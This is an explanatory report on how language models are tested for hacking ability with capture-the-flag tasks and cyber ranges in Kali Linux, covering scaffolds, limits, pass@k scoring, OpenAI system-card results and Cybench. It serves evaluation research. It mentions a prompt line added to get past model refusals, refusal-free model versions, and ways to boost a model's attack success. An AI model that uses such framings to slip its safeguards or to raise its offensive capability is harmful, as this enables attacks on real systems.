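# Testing language models for hacking ability in Kali Linux: how tool-use limits, task setup and grading shape the results

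## How a language model is tested for hacking ability

Offensive cyber evaluations test how well a language model can attack computer systems. Developers such as OpenAI run these tests before they release a model, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) run them too, mainly to judge how much harm the model could do if someone misused it. The tester connects the model to software that lets it run commands, read the output and continue. The tester also supplies a target and a machine with hacking tools, and limits how much the model may do. The software, which includes the prompt, tools, memory and stopping rules, is called the *scaffold*. The model and scaffold together are called an *agent*.

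The published result is usually the percentage of tasks the model solved. This percentage depends on the tool-use limit, the available tools and the grading rule as well as on the model.

### The task and the machine

Most tests use capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which come from competitions that human hackers have held since the 1990s. The solver has to recover a hidden string of text, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. The flag is hard to guess, so a solver who produces it has almost certainly reached the place that held it, and a short program can grade the answer by comparing it with the flag.

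OpenAI's system card for its o1 model (2024), the safety report that accompanied the release, sorts the tasks into five categories. In web exploitation, the solver must get the flag over a network from a machine running vulnerable software. Reverse engineering means analysing a program to find its weakness. Binary and network exploitation, which competitors call "pwn", means finding inputs that make a running program reveal the flag. In cryptography tasks, the flag is encrypted or protected by a cryptographic guard. A miscellaneous category covers the remaining tasks. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a public set of 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions, adds forensics, the study of traces in files and systems.

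Difficulty varies widely within each category. OpenAI rates the difficulty of its tasks by the level of competition they come from: high school, collegiate or professional. Zhang and colleagues instead record how long the first human team took to solve each task, which avoids judging difficulty by eye. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

A CTF task typically tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real intruder may have to chain several weaknesses. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, lists the main shortcomings of CTF tasks as a lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring. UK AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines where an agent can attempt a multi-step attack.

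The agent usually works from a machine that runs Kali Linux. According to the Kali Linux project, this is a free, open-source version of Linux, based on the widely used Debian version, with several hundred tools, configurations and scripts for penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses). *Kali Linux Penetration Testing Platform*, a page by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, also lists security research, computer forensics and reverse engineering as uses, which are close to the CTF categories. Kali suits testers because other laboratories can get the same system for free, human professionals already work with it, and the agent doesn't have to use part of its allowance installing software. OpenAI used a "headless" copy, one without a graphical display, which suits a model that reads and writes text.

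### One attempt, from prompt to grade

Zhang and colleagues' software first starts an isolated Kali Linux environment and, for tasks that need one, a separate server that acts as the target. The agent then receives a prompt with the goal, a list of any starter files and the target's network address. The model writes a response that contains one command. The software runs the command on the Kali machine and adds the output to the agent's memory. The model reads the updated memory and writes the next command. Each command and its output make up one tool-use round.

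The Cybench agent's memory held only the opening prompt and the last three responses and outputs, so the model lost earlier discoveries unless it had copied them into its notes. The scaffold required every response to include such notes before the command, in the form of a reflection on the last output, a plan, a line of reasoning and a log of past actions.

The attempt ends when the agent submits an answer or uses up its rounds. A grading program then compares the answer with the true flag and records 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. In Cybench, the agent also scores 1 if the flag appears in the output of one of its commands, even if it never submits the flag. The benchmark score is the proportion of tasks solved.

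An agent's score of zero on a task is informative only if the task can be solved. CTF tasks often depend on old software and several servers, and a broken server can produce the same result as a weak agent. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a working solution script for every task and added an automatic check that each target server responds. Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, the version of the benchmark for UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, includes solution variants that testers can run to verify the tasks.

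### What the tester has to set

Before the first command runs, somebody has to fix at least the following.

| Setting | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Round cap | The most tool-use rounds in one attempt |
| Token budget | The most text, in tokens (short pieces of words), that the agent may read and write in one attempt |
| Time or cost cap | The most minutes or money that one attempt may take |
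| Attempts | How many times the agent may start the task afresh |
| Submissions | How many flags the agent may hand in within one attempt |
| Tools | The programs and programming languages at the agent's disposal |
| Hints | Whether the prompt breaks the task into steps or points to the weakness |
| Internet access | Whether the agent can search the web or download software |
| Starting position | Which files, passwords or network access the agent has at the outset |
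| Safeguards | Whether the model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests |

In *Capture the Flags* (2026), a study of how agents cope with altered versions of known tasks, each agent made five attempts per task and could submit up to three flags per attempt. It had 200,000 tokens, a command line, Python and a tool for submitting flags. On InterCode tasks, which are at high-school level, an attempt also ended after 50 messages. Cybench tasks had no message limit.

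Attempts and submissions are easy to confuse, partly because testers call both "attempts". After a wrong submission, the agent continues with its memory and its changes to the system intact, but a new attempt resets both. Five attempts with three submissions each therefore give the agent five independent chances, not fifteen.

Message limits are also easy to misread. An older edition of the documentation for Inspect Evals' *Cybench* gives a default limit of 30 messages. If the software counts each command as one message and each output as another, that limit allows at most 15 rounds of command and output.

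A round cap favours agents that do a lot in each step, because a single round may hold either a five-word command that lists the files in a folder or a 300-line script that does the work of twenty such commands. A token budget favours agents that are brief. With many scaffolds, token use also grows faster than the number of rounds, because the scaffold sends the model the entire history again at every round. In a hypothetical case where each round adds 1,000 tokens to the history and the tester counts every token the model reads, thirty rounds use 465,000 tokens and sixty rounds use 1,830,000, almost four times as many.

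Token limits can also apply to a single response. Zhang and colleagues at first allowed 2,000 output tokens per response, but OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, often returned nothing. They raised its limit to 32,768. Otherwise, the results would have counted running out of tokens as a failure of hacking ability.

A time cap can limit either elapsed time or working time, a distinction made in UK AISI's *inspect ai.util*, part of the manual for Inspect. Working time excludes waits, such as those for an overloaded model service to accept a request. If a tester caps elapsed time instead, the results depend partly on how busy the service was that day.

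Hints, tools and starting position change the task. In one mode of Cybench, the agent answers a series of smaller questions that lead to the flag, with five rounds for each. In another variant, it can search the web. An agent that starts with a valid password has a different task from one that starts with only an address. UK AISI built Inspect Cyber, an extension of Inspect that lets researchers create variants of a test with different prompts or permissions, so they can change one thing and keep the rest the same.

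Safeguards affect the results because a model scores zero whether it refuses a task or is unable to do it. OpenAI distinguishes "pre-mitigation" models, research versions without the additional safety training, from "post-mitigation" models, which have it. Zhang and colleagues encountered refusals while testing prompts, so they added a line telling the agent that it was a cybersecurity expert taking part in a challenge. After that, only two of the eight models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still sometimes refused. A test of what an attacker could do with a model has to remove refusals or at least count them separately, because attackers work hard to get around them.

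### The cap as a cut-off

Whatever the unit, a limit stops some attempts before they finish. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains that Inspect still scores these attempts, "nearly always" as incorrect. An agent stopped one command short of the flag then gets the same zero as an agent that had made no progress.

In a hypothetical test, an agent makes 100 attempts at a task, of which 20 succeed by round 30, 32 by round 60 and 40 by round 120. A tester who caps attempts at 30 rounds would report a success rate of 20%, while caps of 60 and 120 would give 32% and 40%. OpenAI's 2024 tests used caps of 30 and 60. Of the 80 attempts that fail under the 30-round cap, 20 would have found the flag by round 120. This assumes that the agent works the same way under every cap. An agent whose prompt states the limit might hurry, or skip a slow approach that would have worked.

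The other 60 attempts are harder to interpret. Some might succeed by round 500, while others would never succeed, though not necessarily for lack of skill. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised the round cap from 10 to 30 on three sets of CTF tasks, using one openly available model of moderate size. The success rate rose markedly, but each further increase in the cap helped less. The agent often got stuck in a loop, issuing the same command repeatedly. Long attempts could also exceed the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. More rounds fix neither problem, but a better scaffold might. So when the success rate stops rising, the agent has reached its limit, but the model inside it may not have.

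Testers can check whether their cap on rounds affected the results. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), which concerns a security audit rather than a CTF, set a cap of 40 rounds for a task whose reference solution takes six to eight steps. Every attempt ended on its own after 3 to 28 rounds, so the cap did not limit the agents. Reporting this takes little effort and rules out one explanation for a failure, but the agent may still have stopped too soon. In the joint testing exercise *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model typically used up its tokens on the tasks it failed, while another gave up long before the limit. Wei and colleagues removed the give-up option from their scaffold to keep the agent working. They advise testers to raise both the rounds and the attempts until the success rate levels off,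 and to publish the evidence that it has.

### One attempt or several

A language model generates text partly at random, so the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next under identical settings. Testers therefore repeat the task and have to decide how to combine the results. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With k = 1, it is the success rate of a single attempt.

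To estimate it, the tester runs n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the formula that testers still use:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those picks in which every attempt failed. The fraction is therefore the probability that all k attempts failed, and subtracting it from one gives the probability that at least one succeeded. For a whole benchmark, the tester averages this probability over the tasks.

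If a model succeeds in one of ten attempts, its pass@1 is 10%. Its pass@5 is 50%, because 126 of the 252 ways to choose five of those attempts include the successful one. A report could correctly give either figure as the headline result for the same ten attempts.

Chen and colleagues showed that a simpler calculation, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the observed success rate, is biased. On the same data it gives 41%. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), which treats the unbiased formula above as standard practice, notes that the simpler calculation systematically gives results that are too low. The unbiased formula cannot make up for having too few attempts. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate of 3% or of 30%, but pass@10 from those ten attempts is 100%.

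Some tests count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. The original study of Google DeepMind's CTF set used this rule with ten attempts per task, and the Inspect Evals version, *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, also runs each task ten times by default. Under the original study's rule, an agent with a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt would solve a task about 65% of the time.

Whether to report pass@k or pass@1 depends on the kind of attacker being considered. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from targets that keep a trace of what has happened to them. An attacker who copies a program to their own computer can reset it and loses only time and computing power when an attempt fails, so pass@k is the natural measure. If a login page locks the account after several failures, the attacker may get only one real chance, and pass@1 is closer to the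 truth.

The attacker must also be able to tell a success from a failure. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle pick the best of k results. They tested program writing, where one model solved 28.8% of problems with a single sample and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure is little use to a programmer who has no tests and cannot tell which of the hundred programs works. Repeated attempts are more useful in hacking because, as Wei and colleagues observe, an intruder who has gained access or is reading a secret file usually knows it.

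Many real attacks fall between these cases. A criminal who gets one chance at each company can still try a hundred companies, so something like pass@100 matters for that criminal. But CTF tasks rarely include a defender who would notice the first ninety-nine attempts. If a tester reports both pass@1 and pass@k, with n and c for every task, readers can choose which measure to use.

### Why a failure gives only a lower bound

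If an agent recovers the flag by actually solving the task, it can do that task in that setting, even if it fails on later attempts. A failure shows only that one model, with one scaffold and one budget, did not succeed in the attempts the tester allowed. OpenAI calls its own o1 tests a "lower bound" for potential risks because more prompting, further training, longer attempts or a different scaffold could bring out behaviour that its staff did not see. The work of bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation.

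An agent that can complete a task may still fail every attempt in a test by chance. One that succeeds in 10% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. Even a hundred straight failures are just about compatible with a true success rate of 3%, which would be plenty for an attacker who can easily retry. These figures apply only to the agent as tested, before anyone has tried to improve it.

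Wei and colleagues considered a hypothetical attacker with eight hours on a single high-end chip, at a cost of less than $36, and no outside help. On 36 InterCode tasks, the attacker could raise the model's success rate by more than 40% over a baseline of 58%. The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure. This beat plain repetition, so pass@k is not an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve either. The study used easy tasks and a single mid-sized model, so the size of the gain may not carry over to stronger models or harder targets. Some gain is still to be expected, and a developer who calls a model safe because it cannot hack has to show that its score would stay low after this sort of effort.

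## OpenAI's Kali Linux tests, 2024 to 2026

Since August 2024, OpenAI's system cards for new models have included results from a hacking test on a Kali Linux machine. The test consists of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks at high-school, collegiate and professional level. GPT-4o solved 1% of the professional tasks in August 2024, and o3 solved 59% in April 2025. OpenAI changed the test several times in those eight months, and the changes may account for part of the rise. o1-preview has two sets of published scores, and comparing them gives some idea of how large that part could be.

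### From 30 rounds to 60

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, describes a test with 172 tasks in four categories: web exploitation, reverse engineering, remote exploitation and cryptography. The agent had ten attempts per task and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It often began with a reasonable strategy and could correct mistakes in its code. However, it often failed to change strategy when its first one did not work, missed the key insight or carried out its plan badly. It also printed large files that filled its context window, which extra rounds would not have solved.

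A month later, OpenAI tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two models that reason at length before they answer. The 12 September 2024 edition of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* reports that the company had raised the cap to 60 rounds and the number of attempts to twelve. The task set also changed, to "over a hundred" tasks instead of 172, with a fifth category for miscellaneous tasks. An in-house expert checked that each task needed at least two linked steps and that nobody could solve it by copying a textbook example. OpenAI waived this rule for high-school tasks, which it does not use to judge risk.

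OpenAI kept the 60 rounds and twelve attempts in the December 2024 edition of its *o1 System Card*, which covers the finished o1, and in its *o3-mini System Card* of January 2025.

| Model | Date of card | Tasks | Round cap | Attempts | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 172 | 30 | 10 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1-preview, near-final | September 2024 | Over 100 | 60 | 12 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
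| o1-preview, final | September 2024 | Over 100 | 60 | 12 | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-preview, restated | December 2024 | Over 100 | 60 | 12 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1 | December 2024 | Over 100 | 60 | 12 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Over 100, some repaired | 60 | 12 | 61% | 21% | 21% |

The GPT-4o and o1-preview tests differed in the cap, the number of attempts and the task set as well as the model, so comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of doubling the cap. The two extra attempts probably mattered little. An agent with a one-in-ten chance per attempt would solve a task 72% of the time with twelve attempts, against 65% with ten. OpenAI could have measured the effect of the cap by running one model under both limits, or by counting the attempts that ended at the cap, but it reported neither. A chart in the September card includes GPT-4o at pass@12, which cannot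 be calculated from ten attempts, so OpenAI must have run GPT-4o again or added attempts.

The difficulty levels also don't always match how hard the models found the tasks. In September, o1-preview and o1-mini did better on professional tasks than on collegiate ones. OpenAI explained that the professional subset was much larger and more varied, and that most of the solutions the models found were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. In one case, a model used a simple trick instead of the advanced technique in every public solution guide. A model may therefore solve a professional task without the skill that the label implies.

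### Two sets of scores for o1-preview

In OpenAI's September figures, o1-preview's score on high-school tasks rose from 26.7% for the near-final version to 43.0% for the final one. Neither version solved any collegiate tasks.

In December, OpenAI reported that o1-preview solved 50% of the high-school CTF tasks, 25% of the collegiate tasks and 16% of the professional tasks. It said these results "differ slightly" from those in the earlier card "due to updated evaluation methodology". The high-school score was only seven points higher than in the final September version, but the professional score had more than doubled and the collegiate score had risen from zero.

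The settings that OpenAI disclosed do not explain this. Both cards describe a headless Kali Linux machine, up to 60 rounds, twelve attempts and over a hundred tasks, although the December card gives the rounds and attempts only for o1. Luck is also a poor explanation unless the collegiate subset was very small. In a hypothetical subset of 20 tasks, each with a 25% chance of being solved within twelve attempts, an agent would fail all 20 only about 0.3% of the time. OpenAI may have tested a slightly different version of o1-preview in December, since it warns that the performance of its production models can vary.

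The remaining possible causes are the parts of the test that OpenAI did not itemise, such as the choice of tasks, the prompt, the scaffold and the grading. Broken tasks are one plausible cause. At least one September task failed to start because of a bug, and OpenAI reported in January 2025 that it had fixed startup problems and other bugs in under 10% of the tasks over time. The o3-mini results reflect those fixes, but the scores of o1 and earlier models came from older revisions of the task set, so the fixes may not explain the December figures. Still, a few repairs can have a large effect on one subset. Five repaired tasks would be 5% of a hundred-task set, but a quarter of a twenty-task collegiate subset if all five were in it.

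The restatement matters most for the comparison between o1-preview and o1, because it reverses the result. On the December figures for both models, o1 scores lower than o1-preview at every level. This is the better comparison because both models presumably took the same test. A reader who had only the headline numbers from the two cards would have concluded that o1 was the better hacker, since its December scores are higher than o1-preview's final September scores at every level (46% against 43%, 13% against 0%, and 13% against 7.3%).

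OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following, so the scores reflect both what a model knows about hacking and how well it uses its tools and follows its prompt. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar problem when it tested o1 on a different set of multi-step tasks. Even after adapting the scaffold, METR judged around 70% of the failures to be probably spurious, including failures to use the supplied tools correctly.

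OpenAI rated o1's cybersecurity risk "Low" because, in its judgment, the model did not advance real-world exploitation enough to indicate medium risk. The CTF result supports only the narrower claim that o1 failed about seven in eight of the collegiate and professional tasks when given OpenAI's scaffold and twelve attempts of up to 60 rounds each. It doesn't show how many tasks o1 would have solved with a more suitable scaffold, and the o1-preview scores show that unspecified changes to the test can shift results by as much as 25 points on one subset.

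### Sixteen attempts and the "best set"

OpenAI changed its scoring in February 2025, when it tested deep research, a system that browses the web at length to answer complex questions. The CTF description in the *Deep research System Card* mentions no round cap. It says OpenAI ran 16 attempts, or "rollouts", per task, "recording the pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts". The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* of April 2025 uses the same wording.

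The phrase "best set" could mean several things. Suppose that an agent solves a task once in 16 attempts. The usual estimator for pass@k gives

pass@12 = 1 − C(15, 12) / C(16, 12) = 1 − 455 / 1,820 = 75%

because three quarters of the possible sets of twelve include the successful attempt. If OpenAI instead picked the twelve best attempts, the successful one would always be among them and the task would count as 100%. Any task solved at least once in 16 attempts would then get full marks, so the result would be pass@16 under another name. A further possibility is that OpenAI ran several sets of 16, perhaps with different prompts or tools, and reported the set that did best. The estimator would still give 75% for a single success, but the choice of set would push the overall score up. OpenAI's wording leaves the reading open.

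Even if picking the twelve best attempts inflated the score as much as possible, the true pass@12 would be at least three quarters of the reported score. That worst case would occur if the agent solved no task more than once in 16 attempts, because the usual estimator gives 75% for a task with one success. It gives 95% for two successes and over 99% for three.

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 solved 89% of high-school, 68% of collegiate and 59% of professional tasks. The smaller o4-mini solved 80%, 55% and 41%. Three quarters of 59% is 44%, still more than twice o3-mini's 21% on professional tasks in January. This reading of "best set" could therefore explain some of the rise from 21% to 59%, but not most of it.

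The missing round cap is harder to discount. OpenAI credited the higher scores to "improved tool use and ability to make use of long rollouts". If the agents could now work for more than 60 rounds, some of the gain came from the extra rounds, which would help o3 more than an older model that tended to get stuck. OpenAI would have to rerun o1 or o3-mini without the old cap to find out how much of the gain this explains. In the deep research card, OpenAI cautioned that its earlier scores for o1 and GPT-4o came from slightly older task sets and might be underestimates.

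Internet access also had a large effect. Deep research solved 82%, 55% and 47% of the tasks at the three levels without browsing, and 92%, 91% and 70% with it. OpenAI reviewed the attempts and found many in which the agent had come across crucial steps, or the flag itself, in published write-ups of the same task. It removed these attempts and recalculated the scores using pass@1, because some tasks no longer had twelve valid attempts.

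| Deep research with browsing, pass@1 | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 62.9% | 56.8% | 29.6% |
| Without attempts that found hints or answers | 59.1% | 39% | 17.7% |

After the removal, the scores with and without browsing differed by less than the margin of error, so OpenAI concluded that the apparent gain came mainly from looking up answers. Some agents that found a write-up might have solved the task anyway, and the removal could have missed partial hints, which are hard to spot. Still, the conclusion is reasonable, and it is why OpenAI showed only results without browsing for o3 and o4-mini. A real attacker's agent could browse too, but it would rarely find a published solution for its target.

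Repeated attempts also raised the score. On professional tasks, the same system with browsing scored 29.6% at pass@1 and 70% at pass@12, before OpenAI removed any attempts.

OpenAI rated deep research "Medium" for cybersecurity, one level above o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI does not state in these cards which score separates the levels, but the results narrow it down. O3-mini scored 21% on both harder subsets and stayed below the medium threshold. Deep research met that threshold without browsing, scoring 55% and 47%. With browsing, it scored 91% and 70%, which was still below the high threshold.

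### A harder task set

OpenAI replaced the tasks in the summer of 2025 for its *ChatGPT agent* card, which covers a system that can operate a computer for its user. It added more recent competitions, balanced the categories across difficulty levels and removed tasks that were trivial or tested no meaningful cyber skill. It warned that models score "roughly 30–50% lower" on the new set and that readers should not compare the results with earlier cards. For a fair baseline, it reran o3 and o4-mini on the new tasks. ChatGPT agent performed about as well as both, slightly better on collegiate tasks and slightly worse on the other two levels.

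Testers should do a rerun like this when they change a test, because readers can see from it that the new system's lower score comes from the tasks. They could not have known that from the restated o1-preview figures in December 2024. OpenAI did not make clear whether "30–50%" means percentage points or a proportion of the old score. A professional score of 59% would fall to between 9% and 29% if it means percentage points, and to between 30% and 41% if it means a proportion.

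In August 2025, OpenAI used the same procedure for GPT-5 but no longer named Kali, describing the machine as a "headless Linux box" with common offensive tools installed. This may only be a change of wording. OpenAI tested two GPT-5 models, gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which performed about equally well on the CTF tasks and no better than earlier releases.

| Models | Date | Task set | Round cap | Attempts | Machine | Browsing |
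|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | February 2025 | Over 100 public tasks | Not stated | 16, scored at pass@12 | Kali Linux | Reported on and off |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Over 100 public tasks | Not stated | 16, scored at pass@12 | Kali Linux | Off |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Over 100 public tasks, new and harder | Not stated | 16, scored at pass@12 | Kali Linux | Off in the main comparison |
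| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Over 100 public tasks | Not stated | 16, scored at pass@12 | Linux | Not stated |

OpenAI's CTF descriptions from February to August 2025 give the number of attempts, the measure, the task categories and the rule for sorting tasks by difficulty, but they don't state any limit on rounds, tokens or time. The GPT-5 card does give a turn limit for external tests by Pattern Labs, a security company, which allowed gpt-5-thinking 50 turns on each of the company's own challenges. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Because the limit is stated, readers can consider whether the hard challenges need more than 50 turns.

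### The cyber ranges

OpenAI acknowledged in the deep research card that CTF tasks are a poor model of real operations. The solver has one well-defined task, gets a hint about the approach and knows that a weakness exists. So in April 2025, OpenAI added two cyber ranges.

The larger range imitated the network of a small online retailer. It had a Linux machine, a Windows machine, a server for building and testing software, a web server and a cloud storage container with sensitive data. The agent started with access to the Linux machine and had to copy the data out of the cloud storage. The smaller range had only two Linux machines. The agent started on the first and had to reach the second, then gain enough rights there to read protected information. OpenAI made this range easier and less realistic to get a better lower bound on what the models could do.

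OpenAI ran each range under three conditions. In the "normal" condition, the agent received the objective and a login key for the starting machine. In the second, it also received a rough plan as a hint. In the third, it received solver code, a partly written program for the solution. OpenAI ran 30 trials per condition for the retailer and 16 for the smaller range. It reported pass@12 for the first two conditions and pass@1, a stricter measure, for the third.

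None of the models solved either range in the normal condition or with hints. On the retailer network, this included versions of o3 and o4-mini without refusals and versions with browsing. When given solver code, o3 and o4-mini solved both ranges fairly reliably. The older o1 and o3-mini solved only the smaller one, and on the retailer network they did not always read the code properly.

OpenAI also measured how far the agents got by checking their transcripts for milestones, such as a particular password. On the retailer network, the agents made little progress without help. They got much further with the hints, because the plan named the relevant machines and the rough order of the steps, but they got stuck before the step that would have let them run their own commands on the web server. The hints had largely removed the need to explore and plan, so the remaining obstacle was carrying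 out one difficult step. With the solver code, o3 and o4-mini got past this point.

On the smaller range, o4-mini reached every recorded milestone without help but failed at the final step. A pass-or-fail grade would have given it the same score as an agent that never got beyond the first machine.

OpenAI cautioned that the milestones are only a rough guide. It left out several necessary steps that were hard to detect in a transcript. An agent can also reach a milestone without taking the intended steps. In OpenAI's later test on the retailer network, ChatGPT agent identified the web server's username more often than other models did, probably by guessing. It had not broken into the machine where it was supposed to find the name.

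OpenAI concluded that o3 and o4-mini did not pose a high risk of autonomous operations because neither could solve a range without solver code. This is decent evidence about attacks by an unaided agent, because the agents already had a foothold in the network, which a real attacker would have to gain first, and several models failed under two conditions.

But a reported pass@12 of 0% is much weaker evidence about repeated attacks than it appears, because the number of trials was small. An agent with a true success rate of 9.5% per attempt would still fail 30 independent trials in a row 5% of the time, yet an attacker using it would succeed about 70% of the time if allowed twelve attempts. For the smaller range, with 16 trials, the figures are 17% per attempt and 89% over twelve attempts. These success rates are upper limits at 95% confidence, and the true rates may well have been far lower.

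In the tests for its own system card, ChatGPT agent failed all 16 trials on the smaller range in the normal condition. Weeks later, for the GPT-5 card, OpenAI raised the number of trials to 30, and ChatGPT agent solved the range once. The two results are compatible, because an agent that succeeds once in 30 attempts on average has a 58% chance of failing 16 in a row. Yet under the usual estimator, that one success raises pass@12 from 0% to 40%. OpenAI attributed the higher score to the larger number of trials.

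For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI also increased the number of ranges from two to five and sorted them into "light" and "medium" difficulty, with the retailer network as the only medium one. It dropped the solver-code condition because the task had become too easy with the code. It reported pass@12 for agents without hints and pass@1 for agents with them, so comparing the two figures directly would understate how much the hints helped.

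Without hints, gpt-5-thinking solved none of the five ranges. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved the two-machine range in 2 of 30 trials and never solved the others. With hints, gpt-5-thinking occasionally solved two of the light ranges. The mini model consistently solved the two-machine range, solved two other light ranges a few times, and was the first model to solve the retailer network.

Oddly, the smaller model did better. OpenAI thought this was probably because gpt-5-thinking typically ran for a shorter time than gpt-5-thinking-mini. If so, the larger model's zeros may partly be due to its stopping sooner. To find its limits, a tester would have had to keep it running longer, for example with a different prompt or a scaffold that made it continue. OpenAI judged that neither model met the bar for significant cyber risk, because the one range solved without hints required little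 depth and the models needed considerable help with the rest.

### From 27% to 76%

CTF scores rose sharply again in the autumn of 2025, this time with Codex, OpenAI's line of programming models. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports a rise from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The sentence giving these scores doesn't include the difficulty level or the number of attempts. The figures are probably for professional tasks, since the CTF section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* has the heading "Capture-the-flag (professional)". The 27% can't be checked against the text of the GPT-5 card because OpenAI put the CTF scores in a chart.

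If the 27% is a professional score, it also shows why scores from different cards should be compared with care. OpenAI switched to the harder task set in the four months between o3's 59% in April and GPT-5's 27%. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 had half of o3's ability, and OpenAI described the two models as comparable on CTF tasks.

The score rose to 76% in steps. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, gives an intermediate score of 50% for GPT-5-Codex. It also reports that scores on CVE-Bench, a public benchmark built on known flaws in real web applications, rose from 53% for GPT-5-Codex to 80% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The newer model also did better on the cyber ranges, which OpenAI had expanded again, but it did not solve the most complex one. Because the model improved on three different kinds of test, a quirk of the CTF set is unlikely to explain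 the result.

Part of the gain probably came from compaction, which lets a model keep working coherently after it has filled its context window. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* announcement linked compaction to better results in long programming tasks and in cybersecurity. The technique is relevant to a weakness OpenAI had noticed in GPT-4o, which sometimes filled its window with the contents of large files. Compaction also makes it harder to separate the model's ability from the test's conditions, because an agent that can work through several context windows benefits from a generous limit in a way that GPT-4o could not. This hardly matters for estimating risk, as long as users of the model get compaction too. It matters more for comparing models, because some of the 49-point rise may reflect longer attempts, and a reader would need the round or token limits to tell how much.

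OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* lists improved compaction and "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities" among the changes in the next model. According to VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI coding grows teeth*, the model scored 87% on CVE-Bench and had OpenAI's best CTF results so far, which the company again attributed to compaction.

OpenAI called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the most capable cyber model it had deployed but did not rate it "High" in cybersecurity. It treated excellent results on all three tests as necessary for that rating but not sufficient. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* argues that a model that excels at every test should count as at least High, and that a developer who disagrees needs a harder test. This objection has some force. OpenAI had used failure on the ranges as evidence that o3 was safe in this respect, so success on the same kind of test should count as evidence of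 danger. But the ranges are small and OpenAI chose what to put in them, so an agent could solve them all and still fail against a larger network with active defenders.

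## Cybench: one public benchmark run under different limits

OpenAI has not released the software for its CTF test, so outsiders cannot easily repeat it. Partly for this reason, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University built Cybench and published all of its code and data. Several groups have since run it, each with its own limits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, has scored from 15% to 32.5% on Cybench's whole tasks, depending on who ran the test and how they counted.

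### The original test

Of the 40 tasks, 17 come from the HackTheBox competition, 12 from SekaiCTF, 9 from Glacier and 2 from HKCert. Since 16 are cryptography tasks and only 2 are binary exploitation, the total score depends much more on skill at cryptography.

Cybench measures a task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which is objective but rough. For SekaiCTF and Glacier, Zhang and colleagues took the times from automatic announcements. For HackTheBox, they used the fastest time among the eight teams that had solved every task. HKCert kept no record of first solves, so they estimated 52 minutes for one task by assuming that the organisers had released it in the second wave. Small differences in these times between tasks from different competitions therefore mean little.

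In the main test, each agent had one attempt per task, with at most 15 rounds and one chance to submit the flag. Each call to the model could contain up to 6,000 tokens of input and 2,000 tokens of output, except that o1-preview was allowed more output. All these limits could lower a score. The input limit has to cover the opening prompt and the last three rounds, so a long file or program output may not fit, which leaves the agent with only part of the evidence. The output limit can cut off a long script before the model finishes writing it.

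Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks under these rules, GPT-4o 12.5%, and Claude 3 Opus and o1-preview 10% each. The other four models solved between 5% and 7.5%. Between them, the eight models solved 73% of the tasks that had taken the first human team 11 minutes or less, and none that had taken longer.

### Four scaffolds, two models

Zhang and colleagues then tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o with four scaffolds. The standard one required the agent to write notes with every command, and the "action-only" one dropped the notes. The third gave the agent a pseudoterminal, a terminal session that stays open so the agent can type into a running program or interrupt it. The fourth added web search. The round and token limits stayed the same, but each agent now had three attempts, and only the best counted.

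They also ran each scaffold in guided mode, which allows five rounds per question. An early question, or subtask, might ask which file contains the weakness, and the last one always asks for the flag. The agent may answer each question only once. The guided score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent gets the flag, and the subtask score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly.

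| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: unguided | Guided | Subtasks | GPT-4o: unguided | Guided | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 17.5% | 51.1% | 17.5% | 22.5% | 40.1% |
| Action-only | 15.0% | 17.5% | 49.5% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 44.4% |
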